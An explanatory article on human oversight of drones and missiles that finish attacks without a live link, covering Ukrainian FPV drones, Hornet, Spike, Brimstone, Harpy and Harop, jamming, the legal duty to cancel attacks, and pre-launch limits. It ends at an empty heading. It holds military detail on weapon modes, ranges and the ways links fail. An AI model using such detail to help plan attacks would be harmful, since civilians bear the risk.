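# Human oversight of drones that detect and attack targets without a live video link

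## What an operator can see, choose and cancel, with and without a video link

An attack drone is an unmanned aircraft that carries explosives to a target. A pilot on the ground usually flies it by watching video from its camera. The video and the pilot's commands travel over the same radio, satellite or fibre connection, called the live video link, which in war often breaks before the drone reaches its target. Manufacturers have responded with software that keeps a drone on course for its target after the link breaks, and a few weapons reportedly find a target on their own after that point. Human oversight of such weapons concerns what people decide about an attack whose last part nobody can watch or stop.

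Much of the public evidence comes from Ukraine, which built nearly 2 million drones in 2024 according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The study found that software that flies the last stretch raised the success rate of attacks from around 10-20 percent to around 70-80 percent, which is the military motive for using it. CSIS relied on interviews with officers and with manufacturers, who have an interest in good figures, and the study mostly describes conditions in 2024. The scale has grown since. Janes (2026), a defence publisher, reported in September 2026 that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and that most Hornet strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. Both claims rest on one unnamed source. The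 Hornet is an American-made loitering munition, a one-way drone that can wait over an area before it strikes.

### One attack, step by step

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft that its pilot flies using live video from a nose camera. When a pilot uses one to attack a truck on a supply road, the attack has six steps, some of which overlap in practice: find, identify, select, approve, guide and assess.

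Someone first has to find the truck. If a reconnaissance drone has already spotted traffic on the road, the pilot flies to the area and searches the video. If the link drops during the search, a simple drone can at best hold its course. CSIS describes a mode for this in the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system. The pilot may then get the video back once the drone has left the zone of interference. Only a drone with onboard detection (software that finds or classifies objects in the camera picture without sending it to anyone) can keep searching while the link is down.

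Identifying the truck means establishing whether it belongs to an army or a farmer, and whether anyone else is nearby. The link gives the pilot a view, sometimes with an enlarged inset, but it is poorer than outsiders tend to imagine. Cheap analogue video has low resolution, and CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds, in which a truck at 40 km/h travels 22 to 33 metres from where the pilot sees it. Without the link, any identification is left to software. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, explains in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that such software compares the camera image with stored examples and does not understand the situation as an operator does. Its categories are also coarse. ZIR, a Ukrainian kit in the CSIS study, can identify infantry, tanks, trucks, minivans and civilian cars, but even a correct "minivan" label does not show who is inside.

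Next the pilot selects a target, for example one truck in a convoy of four. Detection software can help while the link is up. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) reports that the Hornet's operator sees on-screen prompts showing the type of each detected target, then decides which one to attack. If the pilot has selected a target before contact ends, the drone can keep that selection. If not, either the drone attacks nothing or the software selects a target.

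Approval is the decision to attack the selected object now, in its current surroundings. On some FPV drones, the operator selects and approves with the same finger movement, although the two are nominally separate steps. When the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated its module to CSIS, flipping a single switch put a red square around a moving truck and gave the software control of the flight. CSIS mentions no second confirmation. If the link has already been lost, the pilot must have given any approval earlier in the flight or before launch, when they knew less about the surroundings.

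From here, a software function called target lock keeps steering the drone towards the object the operator has marked, even if the link then fails. While the link lasts, the pilot keeps watching and, with the VGI-9, can still correct the path slightly. Some weapons also have an abort, a command or built-in rule that ends an attack before impact. Without the link, the drone flies on even if a bus pulls up beside the truck, unless the designers provided for that.

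The last step is assessing the damage, which usually takes a second drone. The attacking drone's nose camera stops at impact, so even a perfect video link shows only the approach. If the attacking drone flew its last stretch without a video link, the second drone matters more, because the second drone's picture may be the only evidence of what was hit.

### Why links fail

Jamming means flooding a frequency band with radio energy so that a receiver can't pick out the real signal. Both armies in Ukraine do it constantly. Russian units jam wide areas and also place portable jammers around valuable equipment, so a drone can meet strong interference on its final approach. Ukrainian jamming also frequently interferes with Ukrainian drones, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, whom CSIS names as commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces.

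Terrain can also cut the link without any enemy action. Hills and buildings block radio waves, and at longer distances the curve of the earth does too. The limit beyond which the signal no longer gets through is called the radio horizon. It moves closer as the drone descends, and an attack on a ground target normally ends with a descent. Other drones can relay the signal over obstacles, but CSIS found that relays are not always available or reliable.

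A satellite link is not blocked by the horizon, but its antenna must keep pointing roughly at the sky. The Hornet can communicate through a terminal for Starlink, the American company SpaceX's satellite internet service. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons learned for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that steep dives and hard manoeuvres sometimes make that antenna lose the satellite, according to UNIAN's *Украинские БПЛА научились поражать цель, даже когда РФ глушит связь с оператором*. Jammers near the target, low height and the dive all make the link more likely to break near the end of the attack, when the drone is closest to the target and the picture would have shown the most.

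The company that runs a network can also interrupt it. In October 2026 Ukrainian forces found that connections through Starlink and its military version, Starshield, were failing on fast-moving equipment. A corps in the south-east said in The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026) that at 110 to 120 km/h the connection could drop for 10 to 20 seconds while the drones kept moving. In that time a drone travels about 300 to 670 metres without a video link. A commander quoted in NDTV's *Ukraine's Drones Drop Like Flies From Sky After Starshield Disruption* recalled video feeds suddenly stopping while drones were on their way to Russian targets. Ukraine's defence ministry said on 24 October that both services were working at high speed again, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine's drone warfare vulnerability*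 (2026). Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, denied responsibility for the Starshield limits, and the reason for them remains unclear.

The video and command links can fail separately. If only the video fails, the operator may still be able to send an abort command, but has no current images on which to base that decision. If only the command link fails, the operator can watch the attack but cannot stop it, which is arguably worse for the operator.

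### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe human control by whether a person is in, on or out of the "loop", the cycle from detecting a target to attacking it.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack before it happens. The trade site DroneXL (2026) describes one such case, in which a pilot demonstrated a Ukrainian interceptor against a decoy of the Shahed, a one-way attack drone that Russia launches in large numbers. The pilot flew towards the decoy until its shape was clear on the screen, gave the targeting system its order, let go of the sticks and finally pressed the button for the strike. The interceptor would not have struck if the pilot had not pressed the button.

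With a human on the loop, the system attacks unless a supervising person stops it in time. In its automatic mode, the Phalanx gun on American warships detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can order it to hold fire. How useful this veto is depends on how many seconds the person has to use it. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, warn that a person who is given a decision with too little time or information never had control and becomes the scapegoat for a design fault. The problem gets worse when one person supervises many drones.

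When a human is out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop an individual attack after someone has activated the system. A good example is a naval mine that explodes when it detects the sound of a certain type of ship, which van Diggelen and colleagues use as an example for another purpose. The crew that laid the mine may be hundreds of kilometres away when a ship arrives.

People use these labels loosely. CSIS describes a human-in-the-loop approach in Ukraine in which operators can override the autonomous functions, which by the definitions above is a human on the loop. An operator may also approve a strike without much thought. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote an American delegation to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which argued that an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike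 exercises little if any judgement. The United States had a position to defend, since it prefers the word "judgment" to "control", but the point about reflexes does not depend on that preference.

A larger difficulty is that each label describes the human's role at one moment, and that role can change during a flight. Suppose the FPV drone in the earlier example has an abort command. Until the pilot flips the switch, nothing happens to the truck without the pilot's approval, so the pilot is in the loop. For the next few seconds the software flies the drone, but the pilot still receives video and could call off the attack, so the pilot is on the loop. Then the drone drops behind a row of trees and loses its link. The pilot is out of the loop for the rest of the flight, even though a human chose the truck. Someone could therefore call this weapon "human-controlled" or "autonomous" and cite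 part of the flight as support.

Weapons also differ in when the seeker locks onto a target. In lock-on before launch, the crew locks the seeker onto a particular target while the weapon is still on the launcher. In lock-on after launch, the seeker acquires its target in flight, and a human may or may not choose the target at that point.

### Four questions to ask of every case

A single label cannot describe human oversight across a whole flight, so it helps to ask separately what the operator could see, what a human had chosen, what someone could still cancel, and what record the attack left.

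What the operator could see depends partly on picture quality and partly on timing. The important figure is the time without contact, which is the interval between loss of the link and impact, when no human can see or cancel the attack. Both five seconds and fifty minutes without contact count as a lost link, although they have hardly anything else in common.

A human's choice can be as narrow as one truck or as wide as "any military vehicle in this district before dark". Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that a guided torpedo, at the narrow end of this range, only carries out a decision that humans made before it left the ship. They are less sure about a mine triggered by a sound signature or, at the wide end, an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever its software classifies as a threat, and they conclude that there is no clear boundary between carrying out a decision and making one. People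 the operator never meets may also make the choice. A pilot of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, told CSIS that he receives a document of 15 to 20 pages on the target and the flight, and does not know the analysts who write it.

Accounts differ on whether the Hornet's operator chooses its target. Shumlianskyi says the operator decides which target to engage, and Zhluktenko, speaking of Ukrainian systems generally, says that all of them keep a human very much in the loop. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, says in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* that the Hornet can independently select its target once it is over Russian territory. All of them may be right about different versions or missions. The manufacturer publishes no specifications, so Shumlianskyi relied on Russian examinations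 of wreckage and on media reports, and outsiders cannot easily settle the question.

It matters who can cancel an attack, how, and until when. An operator can abort only while the command channel works. A built-in rule, such as breaking off if the drone loses its lock on the target, needs no channel but covers only the situations the designers foresaw.

Finally, the record of an attack may be saved video, a log of commands, a mission plan like the Lyutyi pilot's, or wreckage. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators recovered a computer module from a drone's remains, with its unencrypted object-recognition software still readable. Such code can show which kinds of object the drone was able to recognise, but it does not by itself prove that the drone chose its own target, because a pilot may still have chosen it. Ukrainian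 firms encrypt their software so that Russia cannot copy it, which would also hinder an investigator after a strike on the wrong people.

### The legal duties, and what happens when nobody can cancel

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places three relevant duties on an attacker. Distinction requires directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians, including doing everything feasible to verify the target and choosing weapons and methods to limit the harm.

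Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the duty of precaution most fully. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the treaty, but the United States has never ratified it. Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack that has been decided on or has already begun "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the objective is not a military one, that it has special protection (a hospital, for example), or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The clause does not specify who must cancel or suspend the attack, or to whom these facts must become apparent.

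With a video link, a pilot who has locked the drone onto a truck can see a school bus draw level with it, and must break off the attack if it would now harm the children out of proportion to the value of the truck. If the link is lost just before the bus appears, nobody knows about the bus until after impact, and lawyers can disagree about whether the attacker has broken the rule on breaking off.

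On one reading of the Protocol's wording, the duty to cancel an attack does not bind a person who can neither see what is happening nor intervene, because the facts must become apparent to somebody. Armies have long used weapons that cannot be recalled, such as artillery shells, and the Protocol does not ban them. The United Kingdom took a similar view when it ratified the treaty in 1998, declaring that the duty extends only to people who have the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its 2005 study of customary law, likewise requires each side to do everything *feasible* to cancel. On this reading, the attacker must meet the duty before launch, or at the latest before the link fails, by verifying the target and allowing for what might change while there is no contact.

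The opposing answer is that the clause exists because things change between a decision and an impact. A shell is typically in the air for a minute or so, while some loitering munitions can stay up for hours. If attackers were excused because they couldn't see the target, an army's duty to civilians would shrink as its view got worse, and it could avoid the duty by buying drones without an abort. Article 57 partly prevents this, since it also requires all feasible precautions in the choice of weapons. An army that could have sent a drone with a dependable link against the same truck would have to explain why it sent one without.

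The first answer fits the text better, and it seems sufficient for a short blind stretch towards a tank in open country, because the pilot could judge beforehand nearly everything that might happen in those few seconds. It becomes less convincing as the blind stretch gets longer. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that deciding in advance leaves more time for moral reflection, but the earlier the decision, the less accurate the information behind it. One of the experts in the UNN article worries about a drone that must fly 200 kilometres on its own, because an error along the way could make it a threat to friendly forces or civilians. A commander who launches such a weapon has to include that uncertainty in the estimate of expected civilian harm, and on some roads at some hours that estimate should rule out a launch.

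Onboard detection makes the wording even harder to apply. Suppose the software detects the bus and correctly labels it, but the link has gone and no built-in rule makes the drone break off the attack. The drafters of 1977 did not have to consider whether the danger has then "become apparent". If only a human's knowledge counts, the attacker is not at fault at the moment of impact, and any fault lies with whoever approved a weapon that could detect the bus but had no instruction to avoid it. In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states adopt new rules to secure human supervision and timely intervention. Governments in the United Nations talks are still arguing over how much human control existing law already requires.

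## Brimstone and Spike missiles: choosing the target before or after launch

Long before small drones existed, armies had to decide when a person chooses the target of an anti-tank missile. *Tendencias de armas contracarro* (Requena Betegón, 2015), a Spanish officer cadet's thesis that draws on army manuals, describes two older missiles, the MILAN 2 and the TOW 2A, which trail a guidance wire as they fly. The gunner has to hold the sight on the tank until the missile hits it, and so can watch throughout and spoil the shot by swinging the sight away. But the enemy can fire back at the launch flash, and a gunner who takes cover has to abandon the missile. "Fire and forget" missiles removed that danger, but they also removed the gunner's control over the missile in flight.

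### Locking on before launch

The Javelin, an American shoulder-fired missile, is a typical lock-on-before-launch weapon. The gunner finds a tank through the sight, locks the missile's seeker (the nose sensor that steers it) onto the tank, and fires. The missile then follows the tank by itself, so the gunner can move to another position straight away. The gunner has seen and chosen that one vehicle but cannot call the missile back.

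The gunner therefore has no contact with the missile during its flight, but the flight is short. EuroSpike's *Spike LR2* gives a speed of 130 to 180 metres per second and a ground-launched range of 5.5 kilometres for a newer missile of the same general type, so a flight to maximum range takes roughly 31 to 42 seconds. The gunner last saw the target less than a minute before the missile arrives. A civilian car can still pull up in that time, but the gunner has seen the road and can judge how likely that is. The seeker was also already on the target while the gunner was looking at it, so nobody has to rely on the missile to find the right vehicle later.

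### Choosing the target from the missile's own picture

Lock-on after launch is a much looser term that covers different ways of choosing a target. A person may pick the target during the flight, using the picture the missile's camera sends back. A person may instead pick a particular target before launch and leave the seeker to find it on its own. Or nobody may pick a particular object, and the missile searches an area for anything that matches a class, such as tanks.

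By the 1980s, the US Army was demonstrating missiles that let a gunner select the target in flight. *The Fiberoptic Guided Missile (FOG-M)* (Jacobs, 1989) describes a missile with a television camera in its nose and an optical fibre that unwound behind it. The gunner sat in a hidden vehicle, selected a target on a video screen and locked on. A fibre-optic FPV drone works in much the same way.

Most versions of Spike, a family of missiles from the Israeli company Rafael, can fly as fire-and-forget weapons, but a fibre or radio link lets the gunner intervene after launch. Requena Betegón explains that a gunner who has fired a Spike LR and then notices a more important vehicle, such as a command post, can move the lock to it. In a manual mode for rain, dust or darkness, the automatic tracker is off and the gunner steers by eye. FlightGlobal describes a mode of the longer-range Spike-ER that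 lets a helicopter gunner launch the missile before locking on to a target.

According to EuroSpike, which sells the missiles in Europe, the gunner can also abort the attack over the link. The missile cannot return, so aborting must mean steering it somewhere harmless or disarming it. Army Technology, a trade site, reports that the operator can disarm Spike NLOS, the largest missile in the family. Requena Betegón reports that the operator of the Mini Spike, a small version used against people and light vehicles, can switch off its fuze in flight to limit harm to bystanders.

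The gunner uses the same link to change targets and to abort, and EuroSpike advertises target changes under the heading of abort capability. The two are very different for oversight, because an abort can only spare people, while a change of target endangers people whom nobody was considering at launch, and the gunner has perhaps twenty seconds to check who they are. The duty to verify a target applies as fully to the new vehicle as to the original one.

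Spike NLOS (non line of sight) delays the choice of target the longest. It reaches 32 kilometres from a ground launcher, so the crew usually cannot see the target when they fire. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* says that navigation equipment takes the missile to a predefined area, where the operator identifies a target through the missile's camera and locks on. Britain bought the missile for use in Iraq in 2007 under the name Exactor and later used it in Afghanistan. According to Think Defence, a British reference site, the missile flew to a set point and the operator guided it over the last 3 kilometres. The operator had the final decision, but had to make it quickly from a poor picture. The site also reports that early versions were so fast that operators found them hard to control, and that the display had much lower resolution than other equipment of the time.

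The British Army withdrew Exactor in 2024, while American interest has grown. According to Lockheed Martin's *Spike NLOS*, the operator has live video and control throughout the flight. The company's *Spike NLOS Down Selected For M-LRPSM Competition* (2025) reports that the US Army chose the system in August 2025 for the first phase of a contract for infantry brigades. Crews can hand over control of the newest version mid-flight, according to The Jerusalem Post's *RAFAEL's new next-gen precision missile can switch controller mid-flight*. After a handover, the person who can abort the attack is not the one who launched the missile, so an investigator would need to know when control changed hands.

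EuroSpike's public descriptions do not explain what the missile does if the link breaks, but the missile's operating modes allow a partial answer. If the gunner has already locked on, the seeker can finish the attack alone, as it does in fire-and-forget mode. The gunner has still chosen the target but, like a Javelin gunner, can no longer abort the attack. If the link breaks before lock-on, the seeker has no chosen target to follow. The missile might continue to its last coordinates, come down early or destroy itself, and a buyer ought to know which. EuroSpike's *Spike NLOS* calls the radio frequencies "immune to jamming", but that is a seller's claim.

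Spike engagements can be recorded. Requena Betegón describes a recording unit that plugs into the launcher and saves the video the gunner sees, in combat as well as in training. On a German vehicle-mounted version, according to Joint Forces News' *MELLS*, the commander has a separate unit for giving the gunner new targets and recording the engagement. An investigator could use such a recording to compare what was on the screen with what the gunner did.

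The Spike family now includes a loitering munition, the L-SPIKE 4X. It can reach a target area 40 kilometres away in five minutes and cruise there for about 25 more, according to Globes' *Rafael unveils new SPIKE missile*. *Nueva versión del misil Spike con capacidad merodeadora*, from Argentina's defence university (UNDEF), describes it as always having a human in the loop, with one operator controlling up to four missiles. The link now has to last for half an hour, compared with less than a minute for the fibre of a Spike LR2.

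### Brimstone: a position, an area and a class

Brimstone is a British air-launched missile made by the European company MBDA. According to FlightGlobal, its designers started from the American Hellfire and intended the missile to attack massed formations of enemy armour. The pilot of a fast jet has no time to inspect a dozen tanks one by one. *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), an RAF squadron leader's briefing to an American audience, puts minimum crew workload first among the requirements. The missile therefore carried a radar seeker and software that could detect and classify vehicles in flight, in any weather.

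In what the RAF calls direct mode, the pilot selects a target with the aircraft's sighting system before releasing Brimstone. Airforce Technology, another trade site, describes Brimstone as a lock-on-after-launch weapon, so the seeker presumably has to find the chosen vehicle once the missile is in the air. As with Javelin, a human has chosen a particular target, but Brimstone's seeker could instead find a similar vehicle nearby that returns a similar radar echo. The pilot cannot check which of the two it has found. Spike's "fire to coordinates" mode has a related weakness, because the person chooses a place and the vehicle may have left it by the time the missile arrives.

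Crews use indirect mode when neither the targets nor their position are visible from the aircraft, according to an RAF description quoted in Think Defence's *Brimstone is a potent and precision-guided anti-armour missile that arms RAF Typhoons*. CSIS describes a missile that searches a preset "kill box" and attacks vehicles it identifies there.

According to Mulholland's briefing, crews in 2006 limited that search by giving each missile a target position, distances at which to start searching, stop searching and destroy itself, and an attack mode. The seeker did not look for targets before the start distance, so it could not select a vehicle short of the search area. Inside the area, the radar scanned the ground and the software classified what it detected. If nothing matched, the missile flew on and destroyed itself at the preset distance. This aborts the attack when the search finds no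 match, but gives no protection if the software misidentifies a vehicle as a target.

Mulholland lists manual entry of these values as a future feature, so in 2006 the crew probably relied on values from mission planning or the aircraft's systems. The people who set the search area may therefore not have been those who released the missile.

When a crew fired several missiles together, the software did more of the target selection. Against a column, a crew could fire three or six missiles, and each attacked a different vehicle according to its order of release. Against an area, a crew could fire up to twelve, and each missile calculated its own search area from the single target position and its place in the firing order. According to Army Technology, the software lowers the chance of two missiles hitting the same vehicle. An instruction to attack the third valid target in a column is more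 specific than an instruction to attack tanks, but the software still determines which vehicle counts as third.

The target classes were tanks, armoured personnel carriers, self-propelled guns and air defence vehicles. In trials in 2005, the RAF fired 22 missiles at stationary and moving targets and scored 21 hits. This is good evidence that Brimstone reached targets it had detected. However, Mulholland does not report how often the software correctly rejected civilian vehicles, which is the figure that matters on a road with traffic. Nobody could correct a mistake after launch, because a data link was still only a planned improvement.

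Investigating a mistake afterwards would also be difficult. The settings show what the crew or planners asked for, but not why the software accepted a particular vehicle as a target. Shephard Media's *MBDA details Brimstone 2 programme achievements* reports that when MBDA tested the later Brimstone 2 against moving targets, it replaced the warhead with transmitting equipment to get evidence of how the guidance had worked. A missile with a live warhead has no room for that equipment, so this evidence would be missing after a real attack.

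### Why the RAF added a laser

British forces in Afghanistan were fighting insurgents who lived and travelled among civilians. Rules of engagement, the orders a government gives its forces on when they may use force, can be stricter than the law. FlightGlobal reports that Brimstone's radar seeker was incompatible with the rules for such conflicts. Defense Media Network, a defence magazine site, explains that a school bus full of children gives much the same radar echo as a pickup truck full of insurgents. The rules required a person to watch the engagement until impact, which was impossible with a missile that had only a radar seeker and no link.

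The Ministry of Defence ordered a fix as an urgent requirement, and MBDA put a laser sensor in the nose beside the radar. Someone has to pick out one vehicle and keep watching it while pointing a laser at it, and the missile homes in on the reflected light. The modified missiles entered service on RAF Tornados in 2008. The British government later said they had been used effectively in Afghanistan and Libya, in *New £14 million contract boosts Brimstone missile stocks*, but this was an announcement of new purchases and not an independent assessment.

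A laser also gives the operator a rough way to cancel an attack. An operator who sees a child beside the target can move the beam to empty ground, and the missile should follow for as long as it is homing on the light. It is less clear how long that lasts in the mode that combines laser and radar. In MBDA's account of the Brimstone 2 tests, the missiles first acquired the laser reflection, matched it to the radar track, and then used the radar to make sure of the hit. Someone might therefore still be watching when moving the beam no longer works. The rule, as Defense Media Network reports it, requires someone to watch, but that does little to protect a bystander if nobody can stop the missile.

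The RAF kept the older method when it added the laser. MBDA (2025) still offers three modes: laser alone, laser and radar together, and fire-and-forget engagement of several targets at once. MBDA's *Precision Attack Weapon* presents the human in the loop as a capability for meeting restrictive rules of engagement, and Janes reports that the newer Brimstone 3A keeps both sensors. The same missile can therefore be under more or less human control, depending on the mode the crew uses.

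British commanders would not use the radar mode where civilian vehicles were mixed in with the enemy's. This does not show that the mode was unlawful, since the rules may have been stricter than the law required. The objection mostly disappears against a column of tanks in open desert, because almost everything the software could match there belongs to an army.

### Is onboard recognition only "fire and forget" again?

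Defenders of drones with onboard recognition can argue that armies have long used missiles that finish an attack alone, so a drone that does the same raises no new problem.

The argument is largely right for a drone with target lock. The pilot has chosen one truck by sight, and the drone then follows it much as a Javelin follows its tank. Drones are slower, so they can fly for longer without the pilot seeing the target. At 100 km/h, a drone needs more than three minutes to cover the 5.5 kilometres that a Spike LR2 flies in well under a minute. But if the pilot locks on from 500 metres, the drone arrives in 18 seconds, and the risk of something changing in that time is similar to the risk a Javelin gunner accepts.

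The argument fails when the human has chosen only a class and an area. Suppose the truck drives away and another of the same model parks in its place. A seeker locked on to the original truck should follow it or lose it. A weapon that searches the area for trucks would attack the second one, and would be working as designed. That truck and whoever was inside would be hit because the software found a match, without anyone having made a decision about it.

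The phrase "fire and forget" is used whether the target is chosen before or after launch, so it is a poor guide to which is meant. Mulholland's list of requirements treats "Autonomous / Fire and Forget" as a single item. Urich (2009), in a short article for the Israeli military, calls a version of Spike NLOS fire-and-forget and then explains that the missile can change course in flight to avoid harming innocents. United States policy is more precise, counting fire-and-forget munitions as semi-autonomous only if an operator has selected the targets.

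Brimstone's indirect mode is the relevant precedent for a drone that searches on its own, and it supports neither side completely. A government bought a weapon that selected individual vehicles by class, so the idea is not new and states did not treat it as forbidden. That country's forces then found that they could not use it among civilians unless a human picked out the target.

Defenders of the drones can fairly reply that camera software separates a bus from a pickup truck far better than Brimstone's radar could. Better recognition would prevent some terrible mistakes, but it would not have solved the whole problem in Afghanistan, where a pickup could carry insurgents or a farmer's family. A person watching video can get that wrong too but, unlike software that only matches shapes, can use more information by waiting, asking for a view from another aircraft, or connecting the truck with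 something seen an hour earlier.

In practice, choosing a class of target can amount to choosing a single object. If a scout sees a lone tank in a field, and a missile searches only that field a few seconds later, then "any tank in this area" describes one tank that a human has seen. Brimstone's point attack, in which several missiles search the same area around one position, can come close to this. If the area is larger or an hour passes, the same instruction may cover vehicles that nobody has seen. The disagreement over the Hornet is partly about whether the operator marks a particular truck on the screen or chooses only a stretch of road and a type of vehicle, then sends the drone across the front line to find one.

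## Harpy and Harop loitering munitions: limits on time and area in place of live control

Brimstone is fast, so its search of a kill box ends soon after launch. A loitering munition can also be told to search an area for a class of target, but it can keep searching for hours. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), a state-owned company, makes two such munitions, Harpy and Harop. Harpy searches for radars and attacks them without a link to an operator, while Harop carries a camera, and an operator on the ground approves the attack and can call it off.

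### Two weapons, with and without an operator

Harpy's seeker is a radio receiver that homes in on radar signals. An air defence crew can normally protect its radar by switching it off. That works poorly against a weapon that circles overhead for hours, because the crew cannot use the radar to detect targets while it is off, and the weapon can attack once it is switched on again. IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls the weapon "fully autonomous" and lists no operator control or abort function. Palladyne AI, an American partner of IAI, gives a mission time of up to nine hours.

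Crews can launch Harpy without knowing where the radar is, according to IAI. Several Harpys can cover one area without getting in each other's way, according to Military Periscope's *Harpy lethal UAV*, an entry in a weapons database. IAI lists no camera, so the crew presumably can't see the attack. The people involved choose a type of emitter and a place to look for it. Nobody can cancel the attack, at least on IAI's description, and the crew can be out of contact with Harpy for the whole flight.

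An investigator would also have little evidence to work with, only the settings the crew entered, the wreckage, and whatever other aircraft or satellites happened to observe. If the attacker's listening stations recorded the signal that Harpy homed in on, the recording could help show whether an air defence battery sent it.

IAI's *HAROP* (2025) also gives an endurance of nine hours for searching a designated area. Fenix Insight's *Harop*, an entry in a munitions database, gives six hours. The two sources may describe different versions or count endurance differently. Harop differs from Harpy more in its seeker, which has a daylight and infrared camera, so it can attack targets that give off no radar signal. IAI lists command posts, supply depots, tanks, air defence systems and uncrewed boats as targets.

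Harop's crew can approve or abort an attack from a control shelter on the ground, according to Airforce Technology. IAI presents the abort as a way to avoid collateral damage. After approving an attack, the operator is on the loop during the dive.

All of this depends on the communication link with the operator. IAI claims that Harop overcomes communication problems because jammers cannot disrupt its satellite navigation, but satellite navigation only provides the munition's position and does not carry video or commands. A Harop could still navigate accurately after losing contact with its operator, and IAI does not explain in its brochure what the munition would do then. A buyer should ask, because IAI also advertises that Harop can locate and identify targets and plan its own attack route. The cautious setting would be to forbid any new attack until the operator is back in contact.

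IAI has since put both seekers into a smaller weapon, the Mini Harpy, which it offers both as fully autonomous and with a "man in the loop". According to Janes, the company said that operators keep control until the last moment and can stop an attack at any stage. As with Harop, this control depends on the link, so an investigator would need to know which mode the crew had selected and whether an operator was still connected.

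### What a commander can limit before launch

Jamming is the main reason to want limits that work without a link. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) examines how people can keep control of weapons that select their own targets. The study came from a joint project of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, for which the two organisations held a workshop in 2019 and had experts work through fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air.

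The study sorts the means of control into limits on the weapon, control of its surroundings (such as keeping civilians out of the area) and supervision by a person who can intervene. An enemy can end this supervision at any time by jamming the link. Boulanin and colleagues therefore want users to plan for jamming and rely more on limits on the weapon itself.

A limit on target type determines what can set off an attack. It works best when everything that fits the description is a military object, such as a naval vessel, and will stay one until the search ends. It works less well for bridges, because a bridge is a target only while an army's use of it, or its position, makes it militarily important.

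A limit on area can keep the search away from a village, and planners can add schools and hospitals to a list of places the weapon must not strike. Both measures work only if the weapon's position is calculated accurately. IAI and Palladyne AI claim that their munitions can operate when satellite navigation is jammed. A careful buyer would test this, because a munition with a navigation error could search the wrong valley without its software registering a breach of the limit.

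A time limit keeps the attack close in time to the information it was based on. If a scout sees an empty road at noon, the road is probably still empty at five past twelve, but it may not be by six. The munition needs only a clock to enforce the limit, and an enemy cannot jam a clock from a distance.

A Harpy destroys itself when it hits something, so each one can make only one attack. The number of attacks still matters because an army can launch many munitions into the same area, and a group of ten can make ten attacks. Boulanin and colleagues expect a user to know how many munitions an attack can deliver.

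The weapon also needs a rule for what to do when it reaches a limit. The study suggests that it could deactivate, destroy itself or return to a specified area. IAI does not explain in its brochure what a Harpy does if it detects no radar within nine hours.

Militaries and governments already use or discuss such limits. In *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'*, the campaign group Article 36 counts all four among the core elements of draft wording in the United Nations talks. United States policy has a clause on time and area, and the organisers of a Ukrainian drone test near Chasiv Yar confined the drones to an area.

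The military objection is that limits remove much of a loitering munition's usefulness. If Harpy searches for only thirty minutes, a radar crew that suspects this can keep its radar off until the search ends. A commander who wants to suppress an air defence battery all afternoon has to accept a long search, keep launching new munitions, or use a weapon with an operator. Launching more munitions costs more, but each launch gives someone a chance to check whether the area has changed.

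### When the attack begins

The legal case for limits depends partly on when an attack starts. On one view, an attack by a weapon like Harpy starts when it detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues argue that it starts at activation, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target description is in danger, even before the weapon detects it. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper, takes the same view, partly because the law requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful, and no person makes any further judgement about targets once such a weapon is active.

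The ICRC argues persuasively that if the attack started only when Harpy's receiver picked up a signal, the duty to verify the target would arise when nobody was there to carry it out. According to the ICRC, a commander must therefore be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. A commander who launches a Harpy at noon with nine hours of fuel must judge at noon what might be beside any radar in the area at nine in the evening. A commander might be able to do this for a small area and a short search, but nobody can do it honestly for a large populated district.

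Some writers see an advantage in deciding early. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, compares the orders given to an autonomous weapon with an advance care directive, a document in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. She proposes an "advance control directive", which responsible people would write without time pressure, after exercises and simulations with the weapon. For operations in which hours pass without an event, she suggests speeding up the simulation so that planners can see how the weapon behaves over a long period.

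This is a sensible way to prepare, and it would leave a better record than a few settings on a launcher. The medical comparison is weaker on consent, because a commander who signs a directive, unlike a patient, accepts a risk to other people who have no say in it. Devitt offers a method but does not specify which legal requirements and operational limits a particular directive would need.

Live supervision also has weaknesses. Boulanin and colleagues review evidence that people are poor at watching machines that mostly work, because their attention drifts and they come to trust the system too much. After American Patriot air defence batteries were involved in two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003, their commander asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A Harop operator nearing the end of a nine-hour search could have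 the same difficulty. Limits on area and time also help with this by shortening the watch and reducing what the operator has to track.

### A worked example

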